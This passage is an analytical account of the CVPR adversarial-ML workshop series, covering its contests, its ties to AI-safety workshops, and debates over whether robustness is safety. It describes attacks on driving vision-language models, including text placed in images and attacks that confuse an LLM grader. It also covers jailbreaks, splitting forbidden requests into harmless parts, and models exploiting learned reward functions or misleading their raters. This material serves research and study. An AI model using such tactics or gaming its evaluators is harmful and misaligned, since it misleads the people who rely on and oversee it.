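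The 2023 contest was again about building robust models. It had two phases, from 31 March to 28 April and from 1 to 31 May. The ArtofRobust Workshop listed ten prize-winning teams, with ¥20,000 for the first and ¥1,500 for each of the last four. The prizes totaled ¥70,000, or about $10,000, a tenth of the sum advertised in 2021. The award list gives ranks but no scores, so it doesn't show how robust the winning models were.

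### 2026: driving questions and a hidden model

The 2026 contest moved from classifiers to vision-language models for driving. Each phase used 200 scenes, each with photographs from six cameras and a set of questions, such as whether the car might collide with something. To mislead the models, entrants could alter the photographs and add text to the end of a question. The first phase ran from 27 March to 20 April and used a model that entrants knew, DriveLM-Agent. The second ran from 27 April to 16 May, and the 21 teams that qualified for it also had to mislead Dolphins, a second driving model whose identity the organisers kept secret.

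Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, scored each answer as

$$(100-c)\times s\times 0.99^{\ell}$$

where c is a mark from 0 to 100 that a language model gave the answer for correctness, s is the average similarity of the six photographs to the originals (1 if unchanged), and ℓ is the number of characters added to the question. An answer marked 20, with a similarity of 0.9 and no added text, scores 80 × 0.9 = 72. Adding 50 characters would multiply that by 0.605 and leave 43.6. Most of the leading teams therefore left the questions alone. Two of the top five instead put visible text or characters into the photographs, which suggests that these models trust writing in a scene too readily. It also shows how the scoring rule steers the attacks, since the rule made text expensive in the question but fairly cheap in the picture.

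The hidden model changed the ranking. The leader of the first phase, team_hymeng, finished fifth, and team_tong rose from eighteenth to second. In 2021, by contrast, the entrant green hand led every stage, even against the secret models. This is probably because the attack program in 2021 could compute gradients on each secret model as it ran, whereas entrants in 2026 had to finish their images in advance.

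Dolphins was not completely hidden, because teams were scored on their average for the two models and could submit twice a day, up to 40 times in the second phase. Over five versions of its attack, team_tong raised its score from 45.90 to 75.93. Some of that gain may have come from real transfer and some from adapting to the scoring server. Separating the two would require testing the attacks on a model that nobody had submitted against.

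The best score rose from 56.81 in the first phase to 76.63 in the second. The second phase also used new scenes, and the published scores are not broken down by model, so the rise doesn't show that the hidden model was easier to attack. A wrong answer to an unaltered question also earns points. During the second phase, team_hymeng improved from 36.71 to 60.63, and 36.71 looks like the score for changing nothing. If so, the winner's attack added about 40 points, and the team in twentieth place, with 36.63, had achieved almost nothing. A published score for unaltered inputs would have settled this, as the white paper did in the vase experiment.

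### From leaderboards to benchmarks

None of the contests with published rules involved a camera. Entrants submitted programs or image files, and the closest test of physical conditions was the 2026 requirement that an attack survive JPEG compression. The scores therefore don't measure whether an attack would work in different light or bad weather. The driving models in 2026 only answered questions about still photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests use video or let the model's answers affect what happens next, and add a track for defences.

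The contest scores don't show a trend over time either, because the organisers changed the task, the models and the scoring rule too much. The scores of 51.104 in 2021 and 76.63 in 2026 are both out of 100, but they can't be compared. To measure progress, the organisers would have had to keep some models and attacks fixed from year to year and add new ones alongside them.

After the 2021 contest, Dong and colleagues put the top five attacks from Track I into a public benchmark, where researchers could test new defences against them and upload new attacks. The contest's winners developed their method further in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), published at the main CVPR conference. They tested it on nearly 50 defences and found lower robust accuracy than existing methods did in every case, using about a tenth of the computation on average. The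 contest's limit on computing time had rewarded teams for giving up on hard images, but it also led to this more efficient test, which other researchers could use.

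## How the series relates to safety workshops at machine-learning conferences

In December 2017, eighteen months before the first CVPR edition, two of the series' founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, helped organise the workshop *Machine Learning and Computer Security* at NeurIPS (then called NIPS). Their co-organisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Chang Liu and Percy Liang. Steinhardt, an AI safety researcher, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and widely read list of research problems in that field.

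The subject was security, though. The organisers wrote that machine learning still lacked a science of security, partly because attackers had many ways in and partly because it had no suitable formal definitions. Their full *Call for Papers* asked mostly for work on attacks, defences and verification, with one line on strategic analysis of future misuse. Four members of the programme committee (Nicholas Carlini, Earlence Fernandes, Papernot and Florian Tramèr) later gave invited talks at the CVPR workshops. A fifth member, Xinyun Chen, helped organise them from 2020.

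### One call for papers, several conferences

The NeurIPS organisers hoped to "chart out important directions for future work and cross-community collaborations". The same phrase appears in at least four later calls, two of them for CVPR.

The most similar workshop is *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. It was held in Long Beach on 14 June 2019, two days before the first CVPR edition in the same city. Several sentences in the two calls for papers are nearly identical, except that one has "privacy" where the other has "computer vision". Both workshops had a submission deadline of 20 May, so the dates don't show who wrote the text first. Li was an author of four of the 33 posters at the ICML workshop, and Song was an author of three.

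In May 2021 Li, Song, Chen and Cihang Xie were among the seven organisers of ICLR's workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*. They described two communities: security researchers, who look for worst-case attacks, and safety researchers, who work on constraints that a system must always satisfy, such as a car never hitting a pedestrian. They wrote on the workshop site (ICLR, 2021) that they aimed to bridge the gap between the two. The topics in ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) included "futuristic concerns about AI safety". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the prizes and travel grants.

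| Workshop | Communities the organisers addressed | Seeks consensus on a "rigorous framework" |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, December 2017 | computer security, machine learning | no |
| ICML, 14 June 2019 | machine learning, security, privacy | yes |
| CVPR, 16 June 2019 | computer vision, security, robust learning | yes |
| ICLR, 7 May 2021 | machine learning, computer security, AI safety | no |
| CVPR, 19 June 2021 | computer vision, security, robust learning | yes |
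| CVPR, June 2026 | computer vision, multimodal learning, AI safety | no |

Li, Song and Chen helped to organise both the CVPR and ICLR workshops in 2021, which were six weeks apart, but only the ICLR call addressed the AI safety community. Perhaps they thought vision researchers wouldn't be interested, or perhaps they and their new partners at Tsinghua and Alibaba reused the 2019 text to save time. By 2026, the subject of the CVPR workshop had changed to vision-language agents, and its organisers did address AI safety researchers.

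Even at ICLR, most of the programme was about security. About ten of the 50 listed papers concern poisoned training data or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger. Two papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have "safe" in the title. Another, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika, Andy Zou, Li and Song, is about moral scenarios for agents trained this way. Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, also joined Li, Hang Su, Yinpeng Dong and others that year to organise ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise*, a workshop on the "prospects and perils" of adversarial machine learning, where Xie spoke. A year later the CVPR organisers gave their own workshop a similar two-sided theme, the "devil and angel".

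### Contact is easier to show than influence

These overlaps show that some of the CVPR organisers knew AI safety researchers and could write for them when they wanted to, but not that ideas from the workshops changed what safety researchers did, or that safety research changed the workshops.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, won an honourable mention at an ICLR workshop in May 2021. Four months later, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and two colleagues cited it in a research agenda for AI safety. The workshop may not have led to that citation, since the RobustBench paper had been public since 2020.

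The field is also small, with few prominent people to invite, so two workshops can share speakers without sharing an agenda. Aleksander Madry, for example, spoke at three CVPR editions, at the ICLR and ICML workshops of 2021, and at ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2022. Shared wording is even weaker evidence of a common agenda, since organisers who are short of time copy old calls for papers.

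### What was on each agenda

Other researchers seem to have classed the series as security research. The reading list for the 2023 ICLR workshop on backdoors lists the CVPR editions of 2020 and 2021 with the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR workshops in the table above, but omits two workshops that were directly about safety.

One of these workshops was SafeML, held at ICLR in 2019, the same year as the first CVPR edition. Its organisers divided safety into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). They worried about systems that optimise for goals people don't share. The 2019 CVPR call for papers overlaps with the robustness part but does not address systems' goals.

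The other omission was the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, which offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Its four areas were robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring included backdoors and anomaly detection, which means spotting unexpected inputs or behaviour. Alignment included keeping agents "corrigible", meaning open to correction by people.

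In 2024, the CVPR workshop took foundation models as its theme, and ICLR held a workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models. The CVPR organisers asked about robustness, while the ICLR organisers also wanted models to match human values and asked about oversight.

CVPR also had its own safety workshop throughout the series. CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2019) met on 17 June, the day after the first adversarial workshop. Its organisers started from an engineering concern. CVPR's *2nd Workshop on Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2020) opened with the complaint that decades-old car-safety standards didn't deal adequately with AI. By 2025 the organisers had widened the scope to "all domains", and the topics in CVPR's *Call for Papers* (2025) ranged from certification and law to adversarial examples.

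| Topic | CVPR adversarial series (calls of 2019, 2021, 2026) | NeurIPS safety, 2022 | ICLR foundation models, 2024 | CVPR safe AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | to attacks | to attacks | in general terms | to attacks and anomalies |
| Unfamiliar data | data drift, 2019 and 2021 | anomaly detection | no mention | yes |
| Backdoors | no mention | yes | no mention | no mention |
| Goals and values | "ethically aligned" agents, 2026 | yes | yes | ethics |
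| Oversight or correction | no mention | yes | yes | certification and legal rules |

All four agendas include robustness. They also nominally include goals and values, but the adversarial series covers these only in a single phrase in its 2026 call. The series had at least one talk on anomaly detection, by Thomas Dietterich in 2020. The organisers Li, Song, Xie and Chen showed an interest in backdoors by accepting several papers on them at ICLR, but no title in the CVPR programmes of 2021 or 2026 mentions backdoors.

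The series' papers overlapped most with those of the other CVPR workshop, *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*. Its 7th edition (2025) includes one paper on adversarial patches and one on how shadows affect traffic-sign recognition, which the adversarial workshop also covered that year.

In an adversarial-example paper, the threat is an outside attacker and the model is the victim. Safety researchers who study goals and deception worry that the model itself may be the threat, for instance because it has learned to mislead the people who rate its work. The series focused on outside attackers, so it lacked work on this possibility, which does not appear in any of the three CVPR calls for papers. The closest paper was SafeGRPO, in the 2026 programme, which covers safety training for models that handle both images and text.

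### Does robustness count as safety?

Lists of safety problems have differed on whether they include adversarial attacks. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents, and robustness there meant coping with conditions unlike those in training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also covered deliberate attacks. It named the same four areas that the NeurIPS workshop used a year later, with robustness first. Steinhardt co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*.

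Part of their case is ordinary security: a detector for malware or intruders is useless if an attacker can slip past it. The more interesting part concerns goals. Suppose developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train one model to score behaviour and a second model to earn high scores. Write R(x) for how good a behaviour x really is and e(x) for the scoring model's error. The second model then looks for

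$$\max_{x}\; \hat R(x)=R(x)+e(x).$$

A system trained on a learned reward function can get a high score by behaving well, or by finding an input where the function's error is large. Such an input is in effect an adversarial example, though no human attacker made it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust.

This gives people who worry only about an AI's goals a reason to care about robustness. But it is a better reason to study robustness than to run the usual experiments. The second model has no perturbation budget, so a scoring model that withstands changes of 8/255 could still fail badly on behaviour far from its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned against focusing too much on small perturbations, and suggested studying visible attacks and attacks that the defender hasn't seen before.

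### Looking for a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had made the criticism more sharply. They looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with changes too small to notice, and couldn't find a convincing one. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must get past a copyright detector, but viewers won't mind a cropped picture. A malware writer needs a program that works, but it doesn't have to resemble any other file.

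They were also unconvinced by the stop sign example. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest known defence for MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. The defence had survived every attack within its own perturbation budget. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read the digit, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the defence, typically within about six tries.

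Many defences also cause more mistakes on ordinary images. An attacker who can submit many images may then not need to perturb them, because the model will eventually misclassify one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, dissented from part of this in the paper itself. He argued that the sheer number of possible mistakes matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that researchers should weigh a defence by how often attackers will be present. If a share p of inputs comes from an attacker, and accuracy is a on ordinary inputs and r on attacked ones, overall accuracy is

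$$(1-p)\,a+p\,r.$$

A defence that lowers a by 5 points and raises r by 45 is therefore worthwhile once attackers supply more than a tenth of the inputs. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, the threshold for one defence was 7.1%. Goodfellow also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that might matter for security later.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the related reply that robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses, because models that beat people on ordinary images can drop to the level of random guessing under attack. This is a good scientific reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the result a security measure.

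Within the CVPR series, the criticism applies most to papers on faint digital noise and to Track I of the 2021 contest. It applies much less to Track II, where entrants could change a picture visibly as long as people still recognised it.

### Is it just capability under another name?

A different doubt is that robustness might improve as models get better, without work by safety researchers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for many safety benchmarks. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

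The researchers ranked 63 vision models by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and again by robustness, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. They did the same for chat models, using a combined score from a dozen general tests instead of ImageNet accuracy. They counted any correlation below 40% as low.

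| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that models find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet, budget 8/255 | −41.8% |
| ANLI: questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: text with typos, rewording and similar changes | 65.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a chatbot's refusals) | −28.4% to −42.8% |

Among the models of 2024, more capable ones did better on naturally hard photographs, but not against PGD or jailbreaks. This counts against the argument that sufficiently intelligent systems will no longer be vulnerable to adversarial examples, an argument Ren and colleagues list as "dubious".

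The vision test most distinct from capability in the study, PGD at 8/255, is the kind for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker. A low correlation means that a benchmark measures something separate from capability, but Ren and colleagues say it doesn't make the benchmark a good one. All 63 vision models had also gone through adversarial training, which often reduces ordinary accuracy, so the negative correlation may partly reflect that trade-off. Hendrycks, who had already argued that robustness was a safety problem, also co-wrote this paper. The study leaves out backdoors and anomaly detection because neither had well-established benchmarks.

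### Language models make it harder

By 2025 some of the field's best-known critics thought it had moved on to harder problems before solving the old ones. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a decade of work hadn't solved even the "toy" problem of small perturbations. They argue that attacks on large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, have spoken at the CVPR workshops.

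The success of an attack is harder to judge for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because "harmful" text has no formal definition, while a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The perturbation budget, which kept an altered image close to an original with a known label, also has no purpose here, because a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb however the prompt is written. Searching for attacks is harder too, because text comes in discrete pieces and gradients are a poor guide to which piece to change. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still found better attacks than software did.

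Researchers often test defences by using another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score without being safe. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat a test on the same model.

These problems only partly apply to the vision-language models in the recent CVPR workshops. An attacker can still adjust an image's pixel values by following a gradient, so the search for an attack is easier than with text alone. But judging the answers is still difficult. In the 2026 contest, a language model graded the driving answers, so an attack that confused the grader would have scored as high as one that confused the driving model.

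Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own position. The best is that the field has done what its critics asked by dropping artificial limits and studying attackers who can do anything. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this is progress in the average case, and that most models still failed against a determined attacker.

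Gilmer and colleagues complained that the problems were too artificial, and seven years later Rando and colleagues complained that they were too vague. Both groups want researchers to say why they are studying an attack. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons. The first is to show that a real system is vulnerable, for which a loose definition of harm may be enough. The second is to advance scientific understanding, which requires a narrow problem with exact rules. The first reason could justify a paper on shadows that hide a traffic sign, and the second could justify a paper on noise of 8/255.
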